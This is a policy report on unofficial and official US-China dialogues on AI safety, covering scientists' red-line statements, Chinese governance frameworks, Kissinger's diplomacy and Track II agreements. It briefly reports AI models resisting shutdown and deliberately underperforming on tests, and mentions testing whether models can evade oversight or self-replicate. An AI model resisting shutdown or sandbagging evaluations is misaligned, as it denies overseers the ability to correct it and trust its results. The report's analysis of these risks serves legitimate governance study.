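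Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, comes closest to a reply. He argues that commercial and national rivalry has put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to correct this. That is a good reason for officials to listen to Bengio or Yao, but it doesn't answer the complaint about selection. The signatories aren't all disinterested either, since some run AI companies and others work in the field that would receive a third of all research spending. A better defence is that people who share a fear don't necessarily agree on what to do about it, yet Chinese executives and a former vice minister accepted audits, market penalties and a list of forbidden abilities.

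None of the statements calls for a general pause in AI development. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports Yao's view that AI can improve people's lives if safety governance works. The Beijing red lines would forbid some systems, but the signatories don't specify when a developer should stop training if it is unsure what a model can do. The Venice statement goes furthest toward slowing development, but its signatories wrote only that states "could" require expert approval before further training. In London, the signatories asked for delays to release and stressed that these need not be permanent.

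It is also unclear what should happen once a system crosses a red line. By April 2026 the signatories were writing that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. They also cited controlled studies in which AI gave "substantial virology uplift", or practical help beyond what people could find on the internet. These capabilities are close to what the Beijing statement forbids, especially on cyberattacks. Yet the London text concentrates on limiting access and repairing defences, and doesn't mention the red lines or ask anyone to withdraw these systems. This may be more practical, but a red line is much less effective if nobody announces when a system has reached it.

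Checking compliance would be difficult for the same reasons as in military AI. A government can count the chips in a data centre more easily than it can prove that a model lacks an ability. The Venice signatories asked for money to develop methods of checking, such as independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The penalty they favoured was loss of market access, but losing the Chinese market would cost American companies little because China already keeps many of their AI products from ordinary users. The threat would work better if many other countries joined in.

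### Uptake in Chinese policy

The clearest trace of the IDAIS statements is in proposals that the founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) circulated in February 2025. Chinese experts launched the association that month at the Paris AI Action Summit and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues reprint the proposals.

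Some of the wording in the CnAISDA document resembles the scientists' earlier statements. In Venice, the scientists asked for more "scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and for "early-warning thresholds". Five months later, the CnAISDA document called for scientific consensus "in terms of risks and red lines" and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might threaten humanity. The Chinese version is weaker, because it calls for early warning of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. The document also said the world should be able to curb the "operation of dangerous models", a phrase that appears in the Beijing statement.

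Four people who had signed the Beijing and Venice statements could have carried these ideas to CnAISDA. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted its launch. Fu announced it at another event in Paris and in a newspaper article, and Zeng had shown a slide about a similar network at the UN the previous September. This is the strongest case of transfer from IDAIS, and it passes the tests on timing and carriers if CnAISDA counts as part of government.

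Fu says the association had government support. Singer and two colleagues find such claims credible but couldn't establish which department was behind it. When they wrote, the association didn't seem to have its own staff or budget, and it didn't test models. They suspect that Chinese leaders backed it largely to get a seat in international discussions. They also trace its origin to the British and American institutes announced at Bletchley, a serious rival explanation. The familiar wording may be there only because the same scientists reused their own phrases. Neither Singer nor the two colleagues had signed an IDAIS statement, but Carnegie published their study, and Carnegie's president had signed the statement from Venice.

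There is less evidence from inside the government. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the group behind CnAISDA may have influenced this. But Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo, didn't sign any of the first four IDAIS statements. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 Zheng warned about losing control of AI that improves itself, so the leadership had at least one other source for the same concern.

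In September 2025 a standards committee under China's internet regulator released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to several passages that resemble the scientists' concerns. Under the framework, developers should exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training, humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, and there should be "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily.

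The framework isn't binding. Many institutions helped write it, including Alibaba and Huawei, and no drafter has publicly credited IDAIS. Human control of AI also wasn't a new idea in China. Fu had led work on principles for controllable AI by 2019, and in 2021 a government advisory body led by Xue published norms that called for AI to always remain under human control. The Chinese participants probably brought this principle to the dialogues rather than learning it there.

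The third version, from September 2026, comes closer to the Beijing red lines on self-improvement and deception. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo that the American AI safety institute MIRI compiled to show China's willingness to cooperate, quotes the new version's warning about "recursive self-improvement". The drafters also listed deception and disobedience as risks, and covered industry reports of models that resisted being shut down or deliberately did badly on tests. Those reports are a simpler explanation for the new language than the Beijing statement, which scientists had signed two and a half years earlier.

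Xi spoke of preventing loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, Rebecca Arcesati calls this his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. She doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by "loss of control" as safety researchers do, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or cybersecurity. Another contributor, Xiaomeng Lu, thinks Beijing began to take the safety of advanced models more seriously as Chinese models caught up with American ones. Neither she nor Arcesati credits IDAIS. Lu sees safety as possible common ground for the official US-China talks.

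Emergency preparedness has made less progress. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a standards body's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Chinese leaders have also kept investing in the technology that worries the scientists. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes general AI as a top priority in the Party's technology planning.

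### Summits and company commitments

Before the scientists met at Ditchley, Britain had chosen frontier risks as the main subject of its AI summit and decided to invite China. At the summit, held soon after the meeting on 1 and 2 November 2023, the United States, China and other governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. The scientists' statement may have reassured some delegates, but there is no direct evidence that it changed the declaration's text.

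The meetings have a slightly stronger link to company promises. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which developers promised to set thresholds for dangerous risks and act when models reached them. 01.AI, whose founder had met the scientists in Beijing, joined in 2025. So did MiniMax, though no one from MiniMax is listed for the first four meetings. But most companies with reason to sign would have felt pressure from the governments hosting the summit, and a chief executive willing to endorse red lines in March may have been willing to sign something similar in May anyway.

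Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later made safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. Wei Kai and Hu Naying both held posts in that alliance, but they signed an IDAIS statement only in July 2025, after the commitments were public. In their case, the industry's work may have influenced the dialogue rather than the other way around. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that CnAISDA promoted a slightly expanded set of commitments that month, without DeepSeek, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

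Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, signed the Shanghai statement, and the organisation now tests frontier models itself. In May 2026 it reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

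## Private talks involving AI companies and Henry Kissinger's circle

Only one employee of a leading American AI company signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, but American companies were already meeting Chinese experts privately by the summer of 2023, before the scientists' first IDAIS meeting. That summer, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, also raised the dangers of AI with Xi Jinping in person. Neither the company meetings nor Kissinger's conversation with Xi is known to have produced a joint text.

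### The Geneva company meetings of 2023

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian AI company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The public account of these meetings comes from that one report, which cited several unnamed people who knew about them. Many other outlets summarized the report without independently confirming it.

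The companies sent scientists and policy experts, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that specialises in conflict regions, convened the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. Google DeepMind was briefed but didn't take part, DailyAI reported.

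The participants discussed misuse of AI, its threats to society and possible countermeasures, and said that the talks helped encourage investment in safety research. The White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings, according to Ben's Bites, a newsletter that misdates them to 2022. This does not mean that the governments approved the meetings, and it is unclear whether officials learned what anyone said there. The meetings were separate from the official talks that the US and Chinese governments held in Geneva in May 2024.

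The US side included people who build frontier models, but the big Chinese developers were absent. This made it harder to compare how companies in each country test their models, though the two sides could still compare opinions about risk.

It is unclear whether the Shaikh Group's meetings continued into 2025 or 2026. Anthropic had another channel, since Michael Sellitto was taking part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue.

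### Kissinger's last visit to Beijing

Kissinger flew to Beijing in July 2023, soon after his hundredth birthday. Xi received him in the guesthouse where Kissinger had secretly met Premier Zhou Enlai in 1971. The Japan Times (2023) described the welcome as a familiar Chinese tactic of enlisting old friends when official talks are going badly. The State Department said Kissinger was travelling as a private citizen, according to *As ties with US worsen* (2024), a news report on China's search for his successor.

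The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reports, without citing a source, that one of Kissinger's messages to Xi was a warning about the catastrophic risks of AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, spoke about Kissinger's interest in AI at the Nixon Library in March 2025. According to the Nixon Foundation's summary of the event, *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025), Kissinger was trying at the age of 100 to start AI arms limitation talks between the United States and China. This is a secondhand account of a friend's recollection, and it does not include Xi's response.

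Schmidt had tutored Kissinger and Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of nuclear strategy, on AI. In *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life*, Allison (2023) recalls telling Kissinger that the subject was "a bridge too far" for two people without technical training. Kissinger disagreed, and for two years they co-chaired a small seminar on whether and how anyone could constrain the most catastrophic uses of AI. Its members included Schmidt, Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Allison names no Chinese members, and the seminar was not a dialogue with China, but it probably shaped what Kissinger said in Beijing.

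### The case for AI arms control

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) drew on the seminar to ask what nuclear history could teach the two AI superpowers. Kissinger and Allison rejected calls for a six-month pause, the abolition of AI, and control by a global governmental body. They argued that each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty, and that no great power has ever forgone a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival.

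Kissinger and Allison put more hope in narrow shared interests. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. Each also feared that terrorists might get hold of the other's weapons, so they told each other how they kept their arsenals secure. Kissinger and Allison thought that the United States and China had a short time to find similar common ground, while no other country could train the most sophisticated AI models.

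Kissinger and Allison acknowledged that their comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is imperfect. Companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear technology, and AI is advancing too quickly for negotiations that take decades. The difference that most weakens their case is that inspectors can count missiles, but the deployment of AI is hard to observe, as they conceded. They wrote that nuclear limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. However, they proposed no way to check compliance with limits on AI.

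Kissinger and Allison proposed something closer to a conversation than to arms control. Biden and Xi would meet privately, and each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. They would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, modelled on Track II, to prepare their next discussion. This reverses the usual order, in which unofficial experts try out ideas before leaders take them up. Kissinger and Allison based their optimism on discussions with "key scientists in both governments", whom they did not name.

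Kissinger and Allison published the essay in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October 2023. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco a month later, discussed AI and, in Allison's account, agreed to set up a working group on it. Allison writes that this gave Kissinger, who died later that November, "some satisfaction", but he doesn't claim that Kissinger brought it about.

Kissinger was exceptionally well placed to take ideas from private talks to officials, because very few private citizens could speak to Xi directly. It is less clear whether the essay's proposal came early enough to influence the summit. It was published beforehand, but officials may already have been planning to discuss AI there. Both governments had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI two weeks before the summit, which is a strong alternative explanation for AI being on the agenda. No official from either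 side has said on the record that Kissinger's warning or the essay made a difference.

### The dialogue led by Mundie and Summers

The Economist reported in August 2024 that American technology executives and former officials had been quietly meeting their Chinese counterparts since Kissinger's visit. These informal meetings, partly about AI, were known as the "Kissinger Dialogues". The article does not name any participants.

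The private talks may be the same meetings as the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue. The Chinese host of that dialogue is the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), an organisation for unofficial diplomacy. Mundie, who wrote the book *Genesis* with Kissinger and Schmidt, co-chairs the American side with Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. The people and dates fit, but CPIFA does not mention Kissinger in its notices, so the link is an inference.

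The second meeting took place by video on 7 August 2024, according to CPIFA (2024), and the third, also by video, on 28 February 2025. CPIFA (2025) lists a senior Chinese team for the third meeting. Wang Chao, the institute's president, chaired it, and the members included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who had both signed IDAIS statements, also attended. A senior vice president of Baidu and the founder of a smaller AI company were there too, so Chinese industry was better represented than in Geneva. CPIFA describes the American team only as a rotating group of leaders from government and business.

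The third round covered current risks in AI governance and recommendations for dealing with them. CPIFA reports that both sides considered the subject important and wanted to keep talking, but it lists no recommendations. Its notices are therefore useful mainly as evidence that the meetings happened and of who attended for China.

This channel continued into 2025. PEN America's *Craig Mundie* (2025), a biography for an April event, states that Mundie "currently co-chairs" a Track II dialogue with China on AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue was still meeting in 2026. Mundie has also argued publicly for cooperation, as the main adviser on a New York Times column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, which warned hawks in both capitals that hostility between the two AI superpowers was too dangerous. Schmidt and Allison were still discussing Kissinger's ideas on AI at Harvard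 in December 2025, but Alma Mater's detailed summary of the event, *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, mentions no channel to Beijing.

Participants in unofficial talks between technology executives and retired officials told The Economist that the technical experts needed to align safety standards were often absent. The magazine reported this in *MAD problem* (2026), published days before Trump met Xi that May.

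### How talking about safety can leak secrets

Technical experts from AI companies are useful in such talks because they know things that outsiders don't, but that knowledge also makes it risky to send them. Writing for IAPS in May 2024, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams distinguished two ways in which a well-meant discussion could harm the speaker's country.

They call the first danger proliferation, meaning that participants spread knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities. Dual-use abilities, such as writing sophisticated code, can serve both civilian and military purposes. Safety research can spread this knowledge because it often makes AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to misbehave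 but also better at following instructions, including a military's. A rival that learned the technique could build more useful weapons software. It might also catch up, and a closer race could lead both countries to cut corners on safety.

The second danger is "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which a participant reveals how advanced a country's AI is when its government wants to keep that secret. Some participants might do this deliberately, to build trust. Others might do so accidentally while describing where their company is investing. A rival that learned that a country was strong in AI-enabled cyber defence could invest in better attacks or avoid cyber conflict. If it learned that the AI running a power grid was easy to fool, it would know what to target. Even accurate information about weapons might embolden a rival that had held back because it was unsure what it faced.

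Disclosure is not always harmful, and governments sometimes choose it to calm a rival. Its effect on an AI race is also uncertain. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which knowing more about rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous. In a newer model, this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Both models assume that each developer acts as one and calculates its interests consistently, which may not be true of real companies. Secrecy is also dangerous, because a government that overestimates its rival will race to match progress the rival hasn't made. But a leak could make the overestimate worse if a participant hinted at a secret project and exaggerated it.

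Companies now announce some information that participants in private talks would once have had to keep secret. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its model Mythos was too good at finding holes in cyber defences to release to the public, and Chinese state media soon wrote about its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". After such an announcement, a hint about the model's abilities at a private meeting would reveal little more, though details of how Anthropic built it would still be valuable.

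### Safer and riskier topics

Guest and Williams think the two sides can still discuss a great deal. They identify seven areas with lower-risk topics, but in each area a slightly different question would be more dangerous to discuss.

| Area | Lower-risk topic | Riskier topic | Why it is riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from having outsiders audit models | Exactly how one developer audits its model for misuse | Could expose the model's design or training data |
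| National regulation | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which risks regulators should tackle first | May draw on abilities seen in unreleased models |
| International rules | Whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Which dangerous abilities will emerge next, based on secret experiments | Shows how far a developer has got |
| Stopping the spread of AI | When researchers should withhold findings | How companies protect a model's weights, the numbers that encode its abilities | Could help a thief get past the protection |
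| Causes of catastrophe | Published research on deceptive models | New problems seen in a secret model | Reveals the model's features and abilities |
| Safety techniques | Detecting when a system behaves abnormally | Improving human feedback in training | Makes a system more capable as well as safer |
| Testing | Whether a model could evade human oversight | Whether a model could help build biological weapons | Teaches a rival how to draw out that ability |

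The lower-risk topics in the first five rows are safer mainly because people can discuss them using public information. The last two rows are more technical. Detecting abnormal behaviour is relatively safe to discuss because it warns people of problems and does little to improve a system's performance.

Guest and Williams make a similar case for research on how AI systems behave when they interact. Failures in these interactions can involve systems with several owners, so no single country can prevent them all. Even simple trading programs contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets. The topic has become more relevant since they wrote, because Baidu and other large Chinese developers have adopted Anthropic's open-source code for how AI agents communicate, according to *MAD problem*.

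The distinction between the two kinds of test is the most useful part of the analysis. Testers often try to make a model show a dangerous ability by wording requests cleverly or training it further, so explaining how to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons may also reveal how to extract that knowledge. It is harder to see how a country could use a model's ability to escape its operators against a rival. The distinction isn't perfect, since methods for testing whether a model can copy itself and keep running on its own might help developers build better agents of any kind.

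If Guest and Williams are right, the two countries can compare tests for loss of control more safely than tests for misuse. Political interest has shifted towards misuse by hackers and biological attackers. Officials may find it easiest to agree on these dangers, but experts can share less about how to test for them.

Another problem with sharing safeguards against misuse is that the two countries don't always agree on what counts as misuse. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so a filter that an American company designed to block instructions for making weapons might help a Chinese company block political criticism.

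Even the safer topics can reveal information. If one delegation keeps raising AI-designed pathogens, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it has seen a model design one. If a company mentions that it has begun testing for a particular danger, listeners may similarly guess that one of its models has shown it. The safest material is also often the least informative, and Guest and Williams admit that several of these discussions would be more productive if participants could refer to unreleased systems. They leave open how to weigh that benefit against the risk, and they set aside espionage at the meetings.

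Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told The Economist that data used to monitor safety are hard to distinguish from information that matters for developing AI. The two countries could avoid this problem by adopting the same tests and each keeping its own results private. As with weapons testing, that would offer only limited reassurance, but it might be the most Beijing would accept, since some people in China suspect that American requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese technology.

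## The National Committee's digital economy dialogue and its written agreements

After each round of the Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy, the American and Chinese participants write a joint text with recommendations for both governments, and the organisers publish it. The company talks in Geneva, by contrast, produced no public text. The American host is the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that has taken part in exchanges with China since the ping-pong diplomacy of 1972. Its first Chinese partner in the dialogue was the Guanchao Cyber Forum, an offshoot of an internet security conference. Since 2022 the partner has been the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund.

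Nearly all the texts, including the latest, are titled *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, so they are easiest to tell apart by meeting date. "Agreement" is a strong word for a document that lists its participants but is unsigned and not binding. The Chinese version of the 2025 text has a more modest title, "consensus memorandum".

### Eight rounds

The dialogue began seven months before the first Brookings-Tsinghua round, but for years the participants mostly discussed data, supply chains and computer chips.

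| Round | Date | Place | AI in the agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–12 March 2019 | Washington | One mention, in the conclusion |
| 2 | 9–10 December 2019 | Sanya | A short section on research, safety and ethics |
| 3 | 2–3 December 2020 | Online | A passing mention as a security concern |
| 4 | 17–18 November 2021 | Online | A passing mention of Chinese AI companies |
| 5 | 19 December 2022 and 13 February 2023 | Online | A call for joint work on uses that pose no security risk |
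| 6 | 9–10 December 2023 | Suzhou | The first long section, including frontier models |
| 7 | 7–8 October 2024 | Washington | Safety institutes, company commitments, official talks |
| 8 | 28–31 October 2025 | Beijing | Loss of control, red lines, extreme risks |

There is no public record of a ninth round in 2026. One may have taken place without its text being published yet, since recent texts have come out three to six months after the meeting. The National Committee's separate economic dialogue, which began in 2010, met in Shanghai in April 2026, according to a notice from SAIF, the finance school that hosted it (*2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai*, 2026).

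Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, has led the American delegation throughout. Xu Lin, chairman of the Green Fund and a former official of China's economic planning agency, leads the Chinese delegation. Other former officials who have taken part include Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, and Chen Xiaogong, a former deputy director of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The October 2024 text lists a serving official of Beijing's city government, which made that round Track 1.5 in the strict sense.

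People from companies have always attended, but few of them build AI models. Americans have come from Intel, the insurer Chubb and the investment firm Vista Equity Partners. The Chinese delegations have included people from Alibaba, the camera maker Hikvision and, in November 2021, ByteDance and the memory chip maker YMTC. In October 2025 neither side brought anyone from a leading AI developer. That meeting had 16 Chinese participants and eight Americans, although the National Committee describes the delegations as evenly divided.

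However, the Chinese side had added people who study AI governance, including Xiao Qian of CISS, who also takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. About two weeks later, according to CISS, that dialogue worked on the meaning of "loss of control". If an idea or wording from these dialogues later turned up in government, Xiao could have carried it from either one.

### How AI risk entered the texts

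In the December 2019 memorandum, participants recommended that the two countries jointly discuss the "safety, security and ethics" of AI. They also wanted officials who worked on AI, 5G and data governance to meet regularly. The first official talks on AI took place more than four years later. But the participants didn't describe any particular danger, and the subject nearly disappeared from the next three texts.

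The participants returned to AI risk in their December 2023 agreement, after governments had taken up the subject. They cited the Bletchley Declaration and Biden and Xi's decision the month before to hold official talks on AI. They wanted rules for the risks of frontier models and a process for reviewing models, but warned against overregulating a technology at an early stage. They advised both governments neither to require nor to forbid the release of open models. Their other proposals included a regularly updated glossary in English and Chinese, and a Track 1.5 process with officials, academics and companies.

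In the October 2024 text, the participants wrote more about institutions than dangers and did not mention loss of control. They suggested that China set up an AI safety institute and that the United States support its entry into the international network of such institutes. They also wanted Chinese companies to join voluntary safety commitments, and the official talks to expand into subjects such as watermarks for AI-generated text and images.

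In 2023 the participants worried about regulating too early. A year later they wrote about artificial general intelligence, "extreme AI risks" and loss of control, and saw "some urgency" in agreeing on a framework for bilateral talks.

### The October 2025 recommendations

On AI, the participants asked the two countries to:

- agree on norms for the use of advanced AI, for example that neither will launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure
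- support the global AI summits and a "minimally viable" governance framework, promote red lines at the UN and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks
- start bilateral talks on AI safety and security, concentrating on compatible methods of testing
- consider joint research on AI for areas such as healthcare, biotechnology and green technology
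- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts, shielded from the ups and downs of the relationship
- discuss high-quality training data, including copyright, ownership and synthetic data (data that computers generate)

In 2024 the participants suggested an earlier version of the first proposal, a "zero option" under which neither country would plant malware in the other's critical digital infrastructure. They compared it to the treaty that abolished intermediate-range nuclear missiles and argued that a total ban is easier to verify than a limit, because a single forbidden item proves a violation. The comparison is weak because inspectors could find missiles and their launchers, while malware is made to stay hidden and its owner is often hard to identify. The 2025 version adds AI data centres but covers only attacks, so a government could arguably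 plant malware in a power grid without breaking the promise, as long as it never activated the malware.

In their proposal on testing, the participants noted that the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", doesn't match American usage. In the United States, they wrote, "AI security" mostly refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking and loss of control. They thought compatible tests were a more realistic near-term goal than identical standards. Compatible tests would let each country understand how the other had tested a model, even if they disagreed about what result was acceptable. The participants did not say which dangers to test for first, although tests for misuse are riskier to share than tests for loss of control.

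The participants chose biotechnology for joint research and called it an area without national security sensitivity. The choice is odd, because the same text lists biological risks among American concerns. Their description may fit an AI system that reads medical scans, but the experts in the INHR talks wanted governments to consider restricting some models trained on sensitive biological data.

The dialogue on loss of control is the most original proposal. It would include people who can see what frontier models do, but no such people were present when the participants proposed it. The participants didn't explain how laboratories could avoid bilateral pressure when both governments regulate them and treat their work as a strategic asset.

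The participants made four recommendations on semiconductors. First, governments should let markets guide investment, avoid building excess capacity and respect intellectual property. Second, they should replace broad restrictions with permits for chips that have no national security use, and create a joint technical group to clarify the licensing criteria and set out how companies can get off control lists. A similar but separate system would cover rare earths and magnets, which China restricts. Third, the two countries should explore projects in the United States that use Chinese technology, such as batteries for AI data centres and robots in factories. Fourth, they should restore academic exchanges and make it easier for Chinese scholars in chips and AI to get American visas.

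The participants described Track II as "often serving as the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on these subjects. They wanted to keep and expand such dialogues as a step towards Track 1.5 and then official talks, and to consider a separate dialogue on the commercial use of AI. They asked for AI companies and telecoms operators to join the talks so that officials would not meet alone. They wanted official talks to start or resume on less sensitive subjects, such as AI in healthcare, biotechnology and green energy. They also asked for contact points and ways of solving problems that would survive a change of government.

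### What the participants leave out to reach agreement

The participants draft the agreements in private, but the texts show how they have handled disputes. In December 2020 they listed topics "To Be Discussed Later", which had no immediate solution because they touched on core interests. These were American internet platforms' access to China, the transfer of controlled technology to military users, and Chinese telecoms companies' access to American technology. In 2021 they printed six complaints from each team under that team's name. In 2023 the Americans added their own paragraph urging China to stop detaining foreign businesspeople or barring them from leaving the country. The 2024 text still had separate accounts of the Chinese and American positions.

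Most of the 2025 text is in a single joint voice, which makes it easier to read but less informative for governments about where the two sides disagree. It omits exit bans, Chinese censorship and civil-military fusion (China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces), all of which earlier texts had mentioned. The National Committee runs a separate dialogue on human rights and the rule of law, so the participants may have thought some of these subjects belonged there. Leaving out civil-military fusion is harder to justify, because Washington gives it as a main reason for restricting chips.

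All the agreements address export controls, but the participants' requests have changed. In the agreement from the winter of 2022–23, they accepted that neither government would soon give up restrictions on the most powerful chips for sensitive uses. They proposed a pilot in which a few Chinese users could buy such chips for civilian work if they submitted to audits. They cited the PCAOB, the American body that oversees auditors, as a model for on-site checks in China. A year later they wrote: "Avoid making national-security-based export restrictions on AI chips." This line appears under a proposal for cooperation in harmless areas such as healthcare, so it may apply only to those areas rather than reject American policy as a whole. In 2024 they asked officials to "consider relaxing" controls for civilian use, with checks on the buyers. By 2025 they expected American restrictions on advanced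 AI chips to continue.

This compromise is fairly realistic, but it depends on distinguishing civilian from military use, and the same chip can train a model to find tumours or tanks. In 2025 the participants proposed using technology to trace supply chains. This could show where a chip went, but not what its owner was training.

Agreement among people with a commercial interest in the chip trade is weak evidence that their governments could agree. American chip companies want to sell to China, and Chinese companies want to buy. People from Intel and the Semiconductor Industry Association helped write some of the earlier texts, and a technology trade association was still represented in 2025. The participants, however, wrote that experts can find solutions that officials "under short-term political pressure" cannot. An official could answer that experts find it easier to agree because they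 won't be blamed if the chips end up in a weapons laboratory.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington also runs unofficial talks on economics. Scott Kennedy, one of its China specialists, told NPR that he has taken part in a wide-ranging economic dialogue that includes AI, and that it helps policy circles understand each side's red lines and decision-making. CSIS has also held a dialogue on the global economic order with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies since 2015, though it is unclear whether Kennedy meant that one. The Shanghai partnership led to CSIS's *Parallel Perspectives on the Global Economic Order*, a collection of American and Chinese essays. Separate essays give governments no agreed proposal to adopt, but contributors can publish them without dropping any complaints.

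### Whether governments adopted the recommendations

The National Committee and the Green Fund send the texts to relevant agencies in both governments, so the dialogue has a documented route for its ideas to reach officials, which most of the other dialogues lack. But no official is known to have credited one of the texts with influencing a decision, and the decisions that most closely match the texts all have other explanations.

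In December 2023 the participants wanted official AI talks to begin before the Seoul summit the following May. The talks in Geneva opened in time, but Biden and Xi had already agreed to hold them. The recommendation for a Chinese safety institute came four months before Chinese experts launched CnAISDA. But Zeng Yi had shown his slide about a similar network at the UN a month before the participants met, and the British and American institutes were an obvious model.

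The October 2025 call for bilateral talks on AI safety looks more promising. In May 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two countries would start a government dialogue on AI, according to CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But many people had been asking for official talks to resume, and the October call was too general to identify as the source of the dialogue. The AI incident channel is more specific, but the participants did not propose it, because their "contact points" were for the digital economy as a whole.

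It is also hard to tell from the cover dates exactly when the texts were written. The 2025 text mentions a TikTok deal that the participants say came after their meeting, so they were still editing the text after they met. They expected that Washington might allow exports of less advanced AI chips, but this can't count as a forecast because the same text describes a levy on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

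The dialogue's members have access to people in power, and some have tried to shape the official talks. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who has attended every round, thinks those talks could create a "crisis management mechanism" with defined red lines, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In an essay published by CISS, Xiao urged both governments to move quickly. Sarah Beran, Biden's former top China official, was about to become the National Committee's president in September 2026, according to NPR.

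In December 2019 the participants recommended keeping disputes in specialised technical fields out of broader trade negotiations. The two governments have since done nearly the reverse with AI. Their teams discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

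## The Geneva talks and the Biden-Xi nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), they affirmed the need for government experts to meet and address the risks of advanced AI. In April 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing to hold the first meeting within weeks, as Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reports.

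Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, attributes the Woodside agreement to officials. In the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he recalls that he and his Chinese counterpart prepared the proposal for their presidents in a series of high-level meetings. If that is right, the essay on AI arms control that Kissinger and Allison published a month before the summit probably came too late to put AI on the agenda, though Kissinger's visit that July could have made Xi more receptive.

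The Washington Times (2024) reports that there were rumours before the Woodside summit that Biden would announce a ban on AI in various weapons, including nuclear warheads. He and Xi announced no such ban in 2023.

### The meeting on 14 May 2024

Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation in Geneva. It also included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. According to the Chinese account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, his delegation included people from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's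 foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

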